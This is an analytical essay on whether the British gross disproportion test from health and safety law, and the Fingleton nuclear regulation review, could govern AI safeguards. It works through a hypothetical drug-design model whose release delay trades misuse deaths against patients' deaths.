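# Benefits lost to AI safeguards and the gross disproportion test

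## The gross disproportion test and the modest sacrifice it assumes

The gross disproportion test is a rule of British health and safety law that requires anyone whose work creates a risk to take a measure that would reduce it, unless the sacrifice involved is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Judges set the rule for coal mines in 1949, and inspectors now use it for factories, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. The sacrifice in those places is almost always money. Safeguards for advanced AI can require another kind of sacrifice, because a measure that slows or restricts an AI system may also delay the good the system would have done, including helping to save lives.

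Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at designing drugs, and its testers find that the same skill would help a determined amateur make a dangerous virus. A regulator asks the company to hold the model back for a year while engineers build a filter against such misuse. The company replies that hospitals are waiting to use the model in the search for a cancer medicine, and that patients will die because the medicine arrives a year late. It does not dispute the danger or say that it cannot afford the delay. The judges of 1949 had no occasion to consider the objection that a safeguard would itself lead to deaths.

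### Two scales in a coal mine

The Coal Mines Act 1911 placed an absolute duty on mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, the underground passages miners use to get about. CASCAIDr's note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner in breach could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach. The Court of Appeal had to decide what that phrase meant.

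British regulators still quote Lord Justice Asquith's explanation of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The term is narrower than "physically possible", so an owner need not do everything that engineering allows. The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice that the precautions involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner who shows a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", has met the burden of proof and is not liable.

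That burden matters as much as the scales do. The owner, not the injured miner, has to show that the sacrifice far outweighed the precaution's benefit, so the owner loses if the evidence is thin or the two scales are close. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, draws the same conclusion in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the standard of risk reduction that the test is used to apply. The guide tells inspectors to presume that the duty-holder, the person or organisation that creates the risk, will adopt the measure. In its two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

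Most decisions need no calculation, because where industry and the regulator have already agreed on good practice, inspectors expect the duty-holder to follow it. The calculation is most useful where established good practice doesn't cover the case. HSE's guide gives the example of new technology with potentially serious consequences.

### The test as a formula

Written as a rule, the test allows a duty-holder to leave a measure out only if

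C > D × v × B

C is the money part of the sacrifice. B is the number of deaths that the measure prevents, on average, over the same period. The value of preventing a fatality, v, converts those deaths into money so that they can be compared with C. D, the disproportion factor, is the multiple of the risk reduction's value that the sacrifice must exceed before the duty-holder may refuse the measure. With D at 1, the formula is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a higher D gives more weight to safety.

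HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the current official figure for v as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is what HSE calls human cost, a monetary estimate of the loss of life and of quality of life. The remaining £570,000 covers items such as lost output, insurance, health care and legal costs. The total is a price for a statistical death, meaning an expected one. A measure that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of death for each of 1,000 workers prevents one statistical death, although nobody can know whose. HSE considers the estimate uncertain and recommends rerunning an appraisal with other values to see whether the answer changes.

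D has no official value, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross, so inspectors rely on rules of thumb. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous installations, puts D at 1 or more, and possibly at 2 or more, where the risk is already close to negligible. The note gives both figures because estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten, so a calculated ratio of 2 may not really differ from 1. Where the risk is almost unacceptable to the regulator, D is at least 10. Between those points, D is a matter of professional judgement. Nuclear inspectors start from similar numbers, which HSE traces to its evidence at the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

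HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets out a framework that sorts risks into three regions. In the broadly acceptable region, below about a 1-in-a-million chance of death per year for any individual, HSE does not usually ask for further measures. Above that is the tolerable region, where people put up with a risk for its benefits, provided that the duty-holder keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The gross disproportion test applies mainly in this region. The unacceptable region begins at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE would rule out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's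 principles.

### A barrier at a chemical plant

Suppose a plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten workers. A blast barrier would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. That reduction of 9 in 100,000 would prevent 0.0009 expected deaths a year, or 0.0225 over the barrier's 25-year life. This total is B, and multiplying it by £2,264,000 gives a benefit of about £51,000. Whether the barrier should be built then depends on its cost.

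| Price of the barrier (C) | C ÷ (v × B) | Ordinary cost-benefit rule | Gross disproportion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | 0.8 | Build it | Build it |
| £80,000 | 1.6 | Leave it out | Build it |
| £200,000 | 3.9 | Leave it out | A matter of judgement |
| £600,000 | 11.8 | Leave it out | Leave it out |

The two rules give different results for the £80,000 barrier. It costs more than its safety benefit is worth, but the gross disproportion test still requires the plant to build it. If the barrier cost £200,000, inspectors would have to decide how close the plant is to the unacceptable region. Each worker's yearly risk is at most 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit for workers, so the plant is somewhere in the middle and a D of 4 or 5 would not be strange.

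HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5 per cent a year, which lowers the £51,000 to about £42,000 but changes no verdict in the table. C is a net cost, so if the barrier also protects equipment that the company would otherwise have to replace, the company subtracts that saving from the barrier's price. An error in the accident estimate would matter more. If the explosion is ten times as likely as the engineers think, the £200,000 barrier costs well under half of what it is worth, and whether to install it is no longer a matter of judgement. For this reason HSE does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as a duty-holder's whole argument.

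### The test and frontier AI

Some uses of AI already fall under the rule. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires duty-holders to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same standard as ALARP. This duty covers risks from AI systems used at work. HSE (2026) recorded in its January board minutes that its regulatory model equips inspectors to assess how well risks are managed where AI is used. Its wider approach to AI is unfinished, and the work it lists under that heading concerns machinery, technical standards and the industries it already regulates. These are quite different from a developer's decision to release a general-purpose model.

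Academics have proposed the test for that decision. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the safety cases that AI developers and government researchers have begun to sketch for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions have borrowed the name from safety engineering without enough of the method, and ALARP is one of the parts they want to add. Engineers measure a risk by combining its probability with its severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite, and no amount of risk reduction would be enough. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty because it lets the owner of the risk deploy the system once further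 reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

I̶t is doubtful that the principle can do this unaided.

If B is infinite, the right-hand side of the formula is infinite too, and no finite cost could excuse a developer. The test therefore gives usable answers only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a safeguard that removes a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction prevents 8,000 expected deaths. At the official v that is worth about £18 billion, and with D at 10 the developer would have to show a cost above £181 billion. Few safeguards cost nearly that much. A developer who wants to refuse one will therefore look for a sacrifice on the same scale as the harm. The obvious candidate is lives forgone, the deaths that happen because a safeguard delays or restricts a beneficial use of AI.

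The risk from frontier AI may also exceed HSE's tolerability limits. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, each member of the public faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the public limit. HSE's framework treats an activity with that much risk as unacceptable whatever its benefits, so comparing costs is irrelevant. HSE describes its limits as guidelines to read with common sense, and it designed them for industrial hazards. Still, anyone who applies the gross disproportion test to frontier AI is assuming either that the risk is much lower than this or that there are exceptional reasons for going ahead.

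### Where the drug-design model differs from the barrier

If the year's hold in the opening case removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, B is 10 and v × B is £22.6 million. If the company loses £150 million in sales, the ratio is 6.6. With D at 10, as it would be for a serious risk to the public, the company has to wait. So far, the test is no harder to apply to a misuse filter or a delay than to a barrier at a chemical plant, although the filter or delay costs more.

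Counting the patients changes this. Suppose the model has a 1-in-10 chance of leading to a medicine that saves 5,000 people a year, and the hold would delay that medicine by a year. The lives forgone, L, are then 500. The plant's barrier cost little compared with the deaths of ten workers, and the practice of favouring safety developed around costs of that kind. Here the claimed loss is fifty times the number of lives protected. But if the regulator were worried about the 1-in-a-million chance of extinction instead of an outbreak, B would be 8,000 and the same 500 deaths would look modest. Whether the sacrifice is small in an AI case therefore depends on two very uncertain estimates.

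The sacrifice is also now measured in lives instead of money. With the barrier, a company spent money to save lives, and v converted between the two, so a D of 10 meant only that the company might have to overspend. With lives on both sides, v cancels out, and the same D of 10 could require a developer to accept up to ten deaths for each one it prevents, which is hard to describe as favouring safety.

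HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites, assumes that a risk-reduction measure costs the operator something. The operator makes the danger, profits from the plant and pays for the barrier. In the opening case the company bears the lost sales, but the patients bear the lost year, and they neither built the model nor had a say in the hold. Their loss also supports the outcome the company wants for commercial reasons. The claim may still be true, but this is a good reason to keep the burden of proof where *Edwards* put it. The company would have to produce evidence that the model is likely to find the medicine, that a year's hold would delay it by a year, and that the company could not give the hospitals supervised access in the meantime. If it could give them that access, most of the loss would again be money, time and trouble.

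The 500 deaths, like the £80,000 in the ordinary case, are still a finite number that a regulator can at least write down next to B. This no longer holds if the company also argues that advanced AI would protect humanity from other causes of extinction, so that delay leaves those dangers in place. Both sides of the comparison would then include the possible loss of everyone, and perhaps of everyone who might have lived later.

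Before any of these numbers matter, the company must establish that deaths among patients who have no connection with it legally count as a sacrifice. Asquith listed money, time and trouble, and in a coal mine the owner bore all three. His list does not clearly include such deaths.

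## Whether benefits lost to the public count as sacrifice

With the chemical plant's blast barrier, it is easy to separate the cost of the safety measure from the benefit of the activity it restrains. The owner pays £80,000, and the plant still makes as much chlorine as before. If an inspector instead closed the plant for a year, the owner would lose a year's profit, and a water company that relies on its chlorine might struggle to keep its supply clean. Any resulting illness among the water company's customers would also be a loss, but the owner would not bear it.

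On the narrow reading of the gross disproportion test, the sacrifice is only what the measure costs the duty-holder, such as equipment, staff time and lost profit. On the wide reading, it also includes what the public loses because the measure stops, delays or shrinks a useful activity. The two readings give the same result for the barrier, but they can give opposite results for the closure and for a year's hold on an AI model that might help find a cancer medicine.

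No court or regulator has had to choose between the readings for an AI model. In Britain, ministers, regulators and lawyers have been arguing since 2025 about which reading should apply to nuclear power.

### Gas burned while a reactor waits

In 2025 the British prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a review of nuclear regulation, so that reactors could be built faster and more cheaply without being less safe. Fingleton (2025) points out in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that a country with less nuclear power burns more gas. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, should produce about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that much from gas would release 4.8 million tonnes of carbon, and the emissions would also damage people's health.

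Fingleton says that regulators cannot take this into account in individual decisions. The government can, and he thinks it should when it decides how much risk is tolerable and what "disproportionate" means. He cites HSE's 2001 framework in support, which describes such matters as "quite proper for Government (as opposed to HSE)" to consider.

Fingleton does not estimate how many people the gas would kill. If it killed one person per terawatt-hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, a year without the reactor would lead to 12 deaths, or about £27 million at the official value of preventing a fatality (v). At an electricity price of £80 a megawatt-hour, the reactor's owner would lose £960 million in sales that year. Those sales already count as sacrifice on the narrow reading, so adding the 12 deaths would raise the total by about 3 per cent and would rarely change a decision. Climate damage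 could add a good deal more. The drug-design model's owner, by contrast, loses £150 million in sales, while the deaths of the 500 patients who die waiting would come to £1.13 billion at the same v. On health effects alone, the choice of reading therefore matters much more for the AI developer than for the reactor's owner.

Existing law might allow the wide reading through one word, "trouble", in Lord Justice Asquith's list in *Edwards*. He presumably meant trouble to the mine owner. Fingleton says ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society, but regulators have sometimes used "trouble" when judging whether a nuclear plant should keep operating. He does not say how often they have done this or how much weight they gave it. If a regulator can read the word that way for a power station, a developer will ask why it should not also cover patients waiting for a medicine.

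The nuclear regulator's official position is stricter. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026) transcribes an April 2026 hearing at which the MP Lizzi Collinge raised the closure of two reactors in 2022, at the height of an energy crisis. Paul Fyfe of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) answered that ONR does not take energy security or defence into account. Andy Mayall of the Environment Agency said his agency has a duty to consider socioeconomic and environmental costs and benefits when it decides on permits. A single power station may therefore deal with two regulators, only one of which can weigh what the public gains from it.

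Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer who served on Fingleton's taskforce, argued for change at the same hearing. He said that people often look at the risks of doing something, but "there is also a risk ...".

### An ambulance, a fire engine and the Compensation Act

The wide reading has some support from Asquith himself. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), three years before *Edwards*, he considered a case in which a bus hit a left-hand-drive wartime ambulance as it turned right. The ambulance driver could not easily signal right turns, but the Court of Appeal found that she had not been negligent. Ambulances were scarce, and the country needed even those that were harder to drive safely. Asquith reasoned that a sufficiently important purpose could justify an abnormal risk. He observed that trains limited to five miles an hour would have fewer accidents, but "our national life would be intolerably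 slowed down".

In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), the court took the same approach to a rescue. Firefighters had to reach a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle. The lorry built to carry their lifting jack was out on another job, so they used one that could not hold the jack securely, and it slipped and injured one of them. He lost his claim. Lord Justice Denning said the firefighter would have won against an ordinary business with no emergency, because the pursuit of profit is very different from "the human end to save life or limb".

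Both were negligence cases, in which a court asks what a reasonable person would have done. *Edwards* concerned a duty imposed by statute, and there Asquith mentioned only money, time and trouble. Perhaps he thought the statute demanded more than ordinary care, or perhaps he never considered the point. The defendant was the National Coal Board, a state body producing the country's main fuel, and Britain had run short of coal in the winter of 1947. Under the wide reading, the Board could have argued that propping every tunnel would leave families without heating.

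Parliament later put part of the negligence approach into section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006. A court hearing a claim for negligence or breach of statutory duty may, but need not, consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a "desirable activity", wholly or in part. The Act does not define "desirable". Section 1 covers only claims for compensation, so it does not apply when an inspector enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

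*Daborn* and *Watt* are harder to apply to an AI developer that could give hospitals supervised access to its model, because that developer has a safer way to serve the same purpose. The ambulance service in *Daborn* had no safer vehicle available, and the fire crew in *Watt* had no time to find one. Denning's distinction between profit and rescue does not fit neatly either, because the developer is pursuing both.

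### How heavily to weight the scales

There is also legal disagreement over the word "gross". In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), textile workers had sued their employers over hearing loss from noise below the limit in official guidance at the time. The Supreme Court ruled largely for the employers, three to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, called the phrase "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that required employers to do all that was reasonably practicable.

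Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. He finds the case law inconsistent, since the test in an early judgment was only whether a precaution's time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate" to the risk. Those who doubt the remark can argue that *Baker* was decided mainly on what a careful employer should have known about noise, so Mance did not need to decide how far the balance should favour safety. HSE has kept the gross disproportion test in its guidance.

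Mance's remark is about the disproportion factor, D, not about what counts as sacrifice. Still, if he is right and D is 1, the narrow reading no longer gives the public much protection from the developer. In the opening case, the lost sales alone were 6.6 times the value of the deaths prevented, so with D at 1 the company could use them to justify releasing the model without mentioning patients.

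Mance also thought that what is reasonably practicable depends on much the same considerations as ordinary care in negligence, so the reasoning of *Daborn* and *Watt* might apply to the statutory test. But he was discussing noise in textile factories, where the employers did not claim to serve an urgent public purpose.

### Factor (f) and the government's answer

Fingleton would drop the gross disproportion test. In Recommendation 8, he asks the government to make regulations under the 1974 Act that require what is "proportionate", judged by six factors. The first three are the nature of the hazard, how likely it is, and how much harm it could do and to how many people. Factor (d) is cost, time and difficulty, which is close to Asquith's list, and (e) is official policy guidance. Factor (f), which follows the wording of the Compensation Act almost exactly, is whether the measure might prevent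 "a desirable activity" from taking place at all, to a particular extent or in a particular way.

Because (f) is separate from (d), a duty-holder could plead the loss of a useful activity in addition to its own costs, without stretching the meaning of "trouble". This is the wide reading, and it goes further than Fingleton's paragraph on gas, where he leaves public benefit to the government and keeps it out of individual decisions. Under factor (f), the benefit would be part of every decision about a measure, and the duty-holder would usually be the first to assess it. The recommendation gives the factors no weights and sets no threshold for how desirable an activity must be, so almost any lawful business could claim that its activity qualifies.

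In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, Nail (2025) expects the change to have important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers reach the same conclusion in *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), because the 1974 Act governs every high-hazard industry. The Act also covers risks from AI used at work, so a company deploying an AI system in a workplace could one day rely on factor (f) too.

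The UK government accepted all of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, but its *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) departs from this one. Ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for employers in the nuclear industry, and said that any option they took forward would maintain the protection of workers and the public. The document does not adopt factor (f) in its account of the planned definition. Instead, ministers would give ONR the power to consider national security, climate and economic growth when carrying out its functions.

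Fingleton's factor (f) would let the operator cite public benefit in its own case, while the government's plan has the regulator weigh it. The government's list leaves out health. A death from gas pollution is not obviously a matter of security, climate or growth, although a regulator who counted the climate benefit of burning less gas would presumably favour the same decisions as one who counted the deaths. Such a list would poorly suit the drug-design model, whose main claimed benefit is to patients.

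Ministers planned to consult on the definition by summer 2026 and finish any changes before the end of the year. A panel of independent experts was to report by June on how the nuclear industry should apply the terms "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable". In May the King's Speech announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but at the end of July barristers at 39 Essex Chambers could find very little information about its contents. They thought the Bill might have to amend the 1974 Act, or create a power to do so, before Recommendation 8 could take effect.

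Progress has been slow. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, which would fit the panel's June deadline. ONR held a public consultation that summer, but *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (nuclear-news, 2026) shows that it concerned the principles inspectors use to assess safety cases, which are separate from the legal meaning of "grossly disproportionate". World Nuclear News' September account, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), mentions neither a new definition nor any findings from the panel. In late November, Bradstock (2026) reported in *UK Races to Rewrite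 Nuclear Rules by 2027* that the government still aimed to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027.

### Judging the benefit once

Radiation protection has an older way of separating benefit from safety. The system of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which British law follows, starts with justification, which means that nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it produces a net benefit. The next step is optimisation, where the operator keeps doses as low as reasonably achievable. Limits also cap the dose any one person may receive.

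In Britain, a minister decides whether a whole class or type of practice is justified, so the decision does not have to be made again for each power station. The UK government (2026) describes one such decision in the outcome of a consultation. The Nuclear Industry Association had applied for a decision on a small modular reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. Emma Reynolds, the secretary of state, considered the application, the public's responses and the views of official consultees, and decided that the reactor was justified.

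This arrangement appeals to anyone who favours the narrow reading because the industry argues for the benefit in public, to somebody answerable to Parliament, and an operator cannot repeat the argument whenever an inspector asks for thicker shielding. HSE's framework contains a looser version of the same idea, since people tolerate risks in its middle region partly for the activity's benefits. An operator who then cites those benefits as a reason to leave out a safety measure has counted them twice.

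The objection works well for shielding, which leaves the supply of electricity unchanged, but less well for a measure that removes the benefit. Suppose a minister approves a reactor expecting it to replace gas from 2035, and safety changes then delay it until 2045. The minister weighed the radiation risk against a benefit that included those ten years. If the regulator cannot consider them under the narrow reading, nobody will have weighed their loss against the safety gained from the changes.

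The system does not completely exclude public benefit from optimisation either. The commission's principle requires operators to take "economic and societal factors" into account, and a shortage of electricity could be a societal factor. Fingleton wants to abolish the justification step for new light-water reactors, the most common type, because he thinks other stages of approval already serve its purpose. If the government abolished that step and also adopted factor (f), arguments about benefit would move from one ministerial decision to many technical ones.

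Britain has no justification step for general-purpose AI models, so the developer decides whether a model is worth releasing. When the developer later cites the model's benefits as a reason not to adopt a safeguard, that may be the first time anyone outside the company has examined them.

### A developer that pleads future cures

In the opening case, the one-year hold prevents ten expected deaths (B) and costs the company £150 million in sales. The medicine, if it exists, would save 5,000 people a year. Under the simplest version of the wide reading, we value the lives forgone (L) at v and add them to the lost sales. With D at 10, the result depends on how likely the model is to lead to the medicine.

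| Chance of the medicine | Lives forgone (L) | Narrow sacrifice ÷ (v × B) | Wide sacrifice ÷ (v × B) | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 6.6 | 56.6 | Wait | Release |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 6.6 | 11.6 | Wait | Release |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.1 | Wait | Wait |

On the wide reading, the company wins if the chance of discovering the medicine is at least about 1 in 150. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, and the company will know more about its model than the regulator does. The two parts of the wide sacrifice, the company's lost sales and the patients' losses, also partly overlap. Hospitals pay for the model partly because they hope it will save patients, so the lost sales already reflect part of what the patients lose.

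The best argument for the narrow reading is that the company does not bear the loss it is pleading. A company that exaggerates the price of a misuse filter has to produce invoices, and it has to pay for the filter. A claim about future cures is easy to make, and by the time anyone can tell whether it was true, the model will have been on sale for years. The company is also likely to count patients' deaths as a loss only when a regulator wants to delay a sale. If 500 deaths are a reason to release the model without a safeguard, they are an equally good reason for the company to spend up to £1.13 billion of its own money on bringing the medicine forward by a year, or to give the model to hospitals free.

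The narrow reading also protects people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefit. A miner's family could reasonably object if the owner left a tunnel unpropped because cheap coal was good for the country. Similarly, the people who would die in an outbreak might not be the cancer patients who stood to benefit.

On the other side, the patients die whether or not the company may cite their deaths. A regulator who may not consider those deaths when ordering the hold has to proceed as if L were zero. If the true figure is 500, that is a much worse error than believing an exaggerated estimate of 550. The company's interest in the result is a good reason to check its evidence, but not to assume that nobody would die. The narrow reading also counts £150 million of lost sales as a sacrifice while leaving out 500 lives, which is hard to justify in a rule designed to protect life.

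These arguments are fairly easy to reconcile because they concern different people. Those for the narrow reading are mostly about what a duty-holder may use as an excuse, while those for the wide reading are mostly about what a public authority may ignore. It would make sense to apply the narrow reading to the developer's own decision and let a public body consider the lives that could be saved without a safeguard before imposing it. The developer could submit evidence about the medicine, but could not release the model based on its own estimate. Fingleton divides responsibility in roughly this way in his paragraph on gas, and the UK government would take a similar approach by giving the extra powers to ONR.

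UK nuclear regulation provides a precedent for making this judgement above the level of the individual duty-holder. In Fingleton's example, a delay in safety improvements at a dockyard could affect the safety of operations at sea. Each duty-holder has to reduce only the risks it controls, so nobody is responsible for the total. Fingleton therefore wants a "controlling mind" to consider all the risks together. The UK government has agreed to give that role to the Ministry of Defence for defence nuclear work and to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority for civil decommissioning.

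Giving a regulator wider powers may make it less independent. In November 2025 the prime minister told nuclear regulators to consider the whole system while keeping their individual decisions independent. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025) finds these instructions "in considerable tension". ONR answers to the Department for Work and Pensions, which the comment interprets as a deliberate way to keep ONR focused on safety. Fingleton traces the arrangement to ONR's origins as a division of HSE. The comment favours leaving ONR to concentrate on safety and creating a separate tribunal, chaired by a High Court judge, to settle disputes with builders within weeks by cost-benefit analysis.

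The tribunal has some appeal for AI. A government that wants economic growth from AI companies may be too ready to believe their claims about cures, and a safety regulator may be too reluctant. A judge would have less of a stake in either answer, and could require the company to show why supervised access would not save the same patients. The judge would need a strict time limit, because a year of argument would have the same effect as a one-year hold.

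The tribunal would also have to decide where the patients belong in the formula. The table adds them to the sacrifice at £2,264,000 each, but they could instead be subtracted from the ten lives that the hold protects. With 500 or 50 lives forgone, the safeguard would then have a negative benefit before anyone applied a disproportion factor.

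## Counting when a safeguard both saves and costs lives

A tribunal could add the patients' deaths to the developer's costs, subtract them from the lives that the safeguard protects, or treat the delay as a separate danger with its own duty. This choice can decide whether a developer has to adopt a safeguard that leads to more deaths than it prevents.

Suppose a one-year hold on an AI model would prevent 100 deaths from misuse (B), lead to 400 deaths by delaying a new medicine (L), and cost the developer £50 million (C). The 400 deaths are an assumption, not an estimate for any real model. To keep the arithmetic simple, let v be £2 million, a little below the official figure, and D be 10.

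### Where to put the lives forgone

The simplest method is to count lives forgone as part of the sacrifice, so that the developer may refuse the hold only if

C + vL > D × v × B

The left side is £50 million plus £800 million, or £850 million, and the right side is £2 billion. The developer therefore has to accept the hold, although four patients die for every person it saves. D multiplies only the lives protected, so each of them counts as £20 million, compared with £2 million for each life forgone.

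Netting avoids this by subtracting lives forgone from lives protected before applying D. The developer may then refuse the hold only if

C > D × v × (B − L)

B − L is −300, which makes the right side −£6 billion. Any cost, even zero, is greater than that, so the developer may refuse the hold whatever it costs. A measure that leads to more deaths than it prevents has no net safety benefit to pay for.

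A third method, with two duties, starts from the idea that delay is itself a risk. If holding the model back leads to deaths, then releasing it is a way to reduce risk, and the developer should have to do so unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. The release would save 400 patients and sacrifice the 100 people whom the hold protects. Leaving money aside, v cancels out, and the developer may withhold the model only if

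B > D × L

Since 100 is not more than 4,000, the developer has to release the model. But the ordinary duty to adopt safeguards still applies, and the developer is excused from it only if L is greater than D × B, which is 1,000. L is 400, so the developer also has to hold the model back, and it cannot do both.

The two duties conflict whenever L/B lies between 1/D and D. With D at 10, this range runs from one life forgone for every ten protected to ten forgone for every one protected. A higher D widens the range, so a regulator who raised D to be stricter about both dangers would issue contradictory orders more often.

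Now suppose the developer can give hospitals supervised access during the hold without making misuse easier, and L falls to 40. If the lost lives are counted as sacrifice, the total cost is £130 million against a threshold of £2 billion. With netting, the hold saves 60 lives overall, so the developer must pay up to £1.2 billion for it, far more than the £50 million it would cost. Both methods now require the hold. The two duties still conflict, because the developer could lawfully withhold the model only if L fell below 10.

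| Lives forgone (L) | Counted as sacrifice | Netting | Two duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 40 | Hold | Hold | Hold and release |
| 400 | Hold | Release | Hold and release |
| 1,200 | Release | Release | Release |

With these figures, netting stops requiring the hold when L reaches 97.5, and the sacrifice method stops requiring it at 975. The gap comes entirely from D. If D were 1, the two inequalities would be identical, since adding vL to one side has the same effect as subtracting it from the other. Anyone who prefers the sacrifice method therefore gives a death the safeguard prevents ten times the weight of a death it leads to. There may be reasons to favour safety in this way, but they have to be about lives rather than money.

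The sacrifice method has the practical advantage of giving a stable answer. An estimate of L could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 400, netting could value the hold at £1.2 billion or reject it even if it were free, while the sacrifice method requires the hold throughout that range. A regulator may like that stability, but at the upper end of the range the hold would lead to a net loss of 300 lives.

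Only the two-duty method limits excessive caution, because it includes a duty to release the model. Under the other methods, a developer may refuse a safeguard that would lead to too many deaths, but it may also adopt the safeguard and let the patients die. Britain's 1974 Act does not seem to impose a duty to release. HSE's note on hazardous installations describes the existing duty as covering risks from the duty-holder's own work activities, and the developer's work did not cause the patients' cancer. Parliament would probably have to create the second duty, and would also have to say which duty prevails when the two conflict.

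### Drums, tankers and patients

British guidance already has a rule for safety measures that move danger from one group to another. In the same note, HSE gives the example of a site that stops storing a hazardous substance in bulk and keeps it in drums instead. People living nearby are safer, but the workers who change the drums face more risk. HSE tells inspectors that "the added risk to those people should be offset against the benefits" of the measure.

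Suppose the drums would prevent 0.05 expected deaths among the neighbours over the life of the site and cause 0.02 among the workers. The net benefit is 0.03 deaths prevented. If D is 10 and v is the official £2,264,000, the company would have to spend up to about £680,000 on the change. If it counted the workers' deaths as a sacrifice, it would have to spend up to about £1.09 million, because it would be giving the neighbours' lives ten times the weight of the workers'.

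HSE's wording fits netting much better than the sacrifice method, although HSE does not write this as a formula. Offsetting the workers' risk against the benefit means subtracting that risk before comparing the benefit with the cost. The operator therefore subtracts deaths caused from deaths prevented, and money saved from money spent, and applies D only when comparing the two results.

It is less clear that the rule covers patients waiting for a medicine. HSE writes about *added* risk, which the drum workers face because they would be safer if the company kept its bulk tank. The patients already have cancer. The hold does not make it worse, but delays a medicine that might have cured it.

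A developer could answer this by pointing to HSE's instruction that operators should compare all their options with the same baseline. The 100 lives protected would be lost if the developer released the model without the hold. Compared with that baseline, the hold also leads to 400 deaths among patients. Compared with a world without the model, the hold causes no patient deaths, but it prevents no deaths from misuse either. A regulator who used the first baseline for B and the second for L would skew the comparison. The regulator could reply that the law makes the developer responsible for dangers it creates and not for illnesses it might cure, but that argument is about responsibility and does not reduce the number of deaths.

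Under the rule, the company must consider the drum workers' risk "only to the extent over which the duty holder exercises control". It employs these workers, trains them and chooses their equipment, so its control is nearly complete. In an earlier version of the guidance, since withdrawn, HSE used the harder example of a site that keeps less of a substance in stock and relies on frequent road tanker deliveries. People along the route then face some of the danger. The company can choose the haulier and perhaps the route, but it cannot control other drivers.

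An AI developer has even less control over whether a patient lives. Researchers would have to use the model to find a promising compound, a drug company to test it, a regulator to approve it, and a hospital to pay for it. Any of them could cause a longer delay than the hold. On a strict interpretation, the developer controls so little that L would be close to zero, so netting would give the same answer as ignoring the patients.

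However, the developer controls the first step, because it decides who can use the model, when and at what price. HSE's phrase "to the extent" also suggests that control is a matter of degree. If the developer can give hospitals supervised access, it has enough control to prevent some of the deaths it cites as a reason to avoid the hold, and it would be odd to let it count those deaths in full.

The limit makes more sense for a company than for a public authority. An authority that orders a hold has chosen the delay itself, and it often also has some power over drug trials and approvals.

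### Side effects of regulation

American lawyers and economists have discussed similar problems since the 1980s as risk-risk trade-offs. Jonathan Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), compares a regulator with a doctor whose treatments have side effects. The doctor tries to reduce a "target risk" but may create "countervailing risks", terms that Wiener had developed with the policy analyst John Graham. Wiener thinks regulators should maximise the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in countervailing risks, which is B − L in the notation used here.

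He rejects the rule "do no harm" because it would forbid any measure with a countervailing risk, however many lives it saved. He also rejects ignoring side effects and trusting some other agency to deal with them. The people harmed by a side effect are often badly organised and have nobody to speak for them, so every agency may overlook them. Patients who might benefit from an undiscovered medicine fit this description quite well, since most of them don't yet know they will need it.

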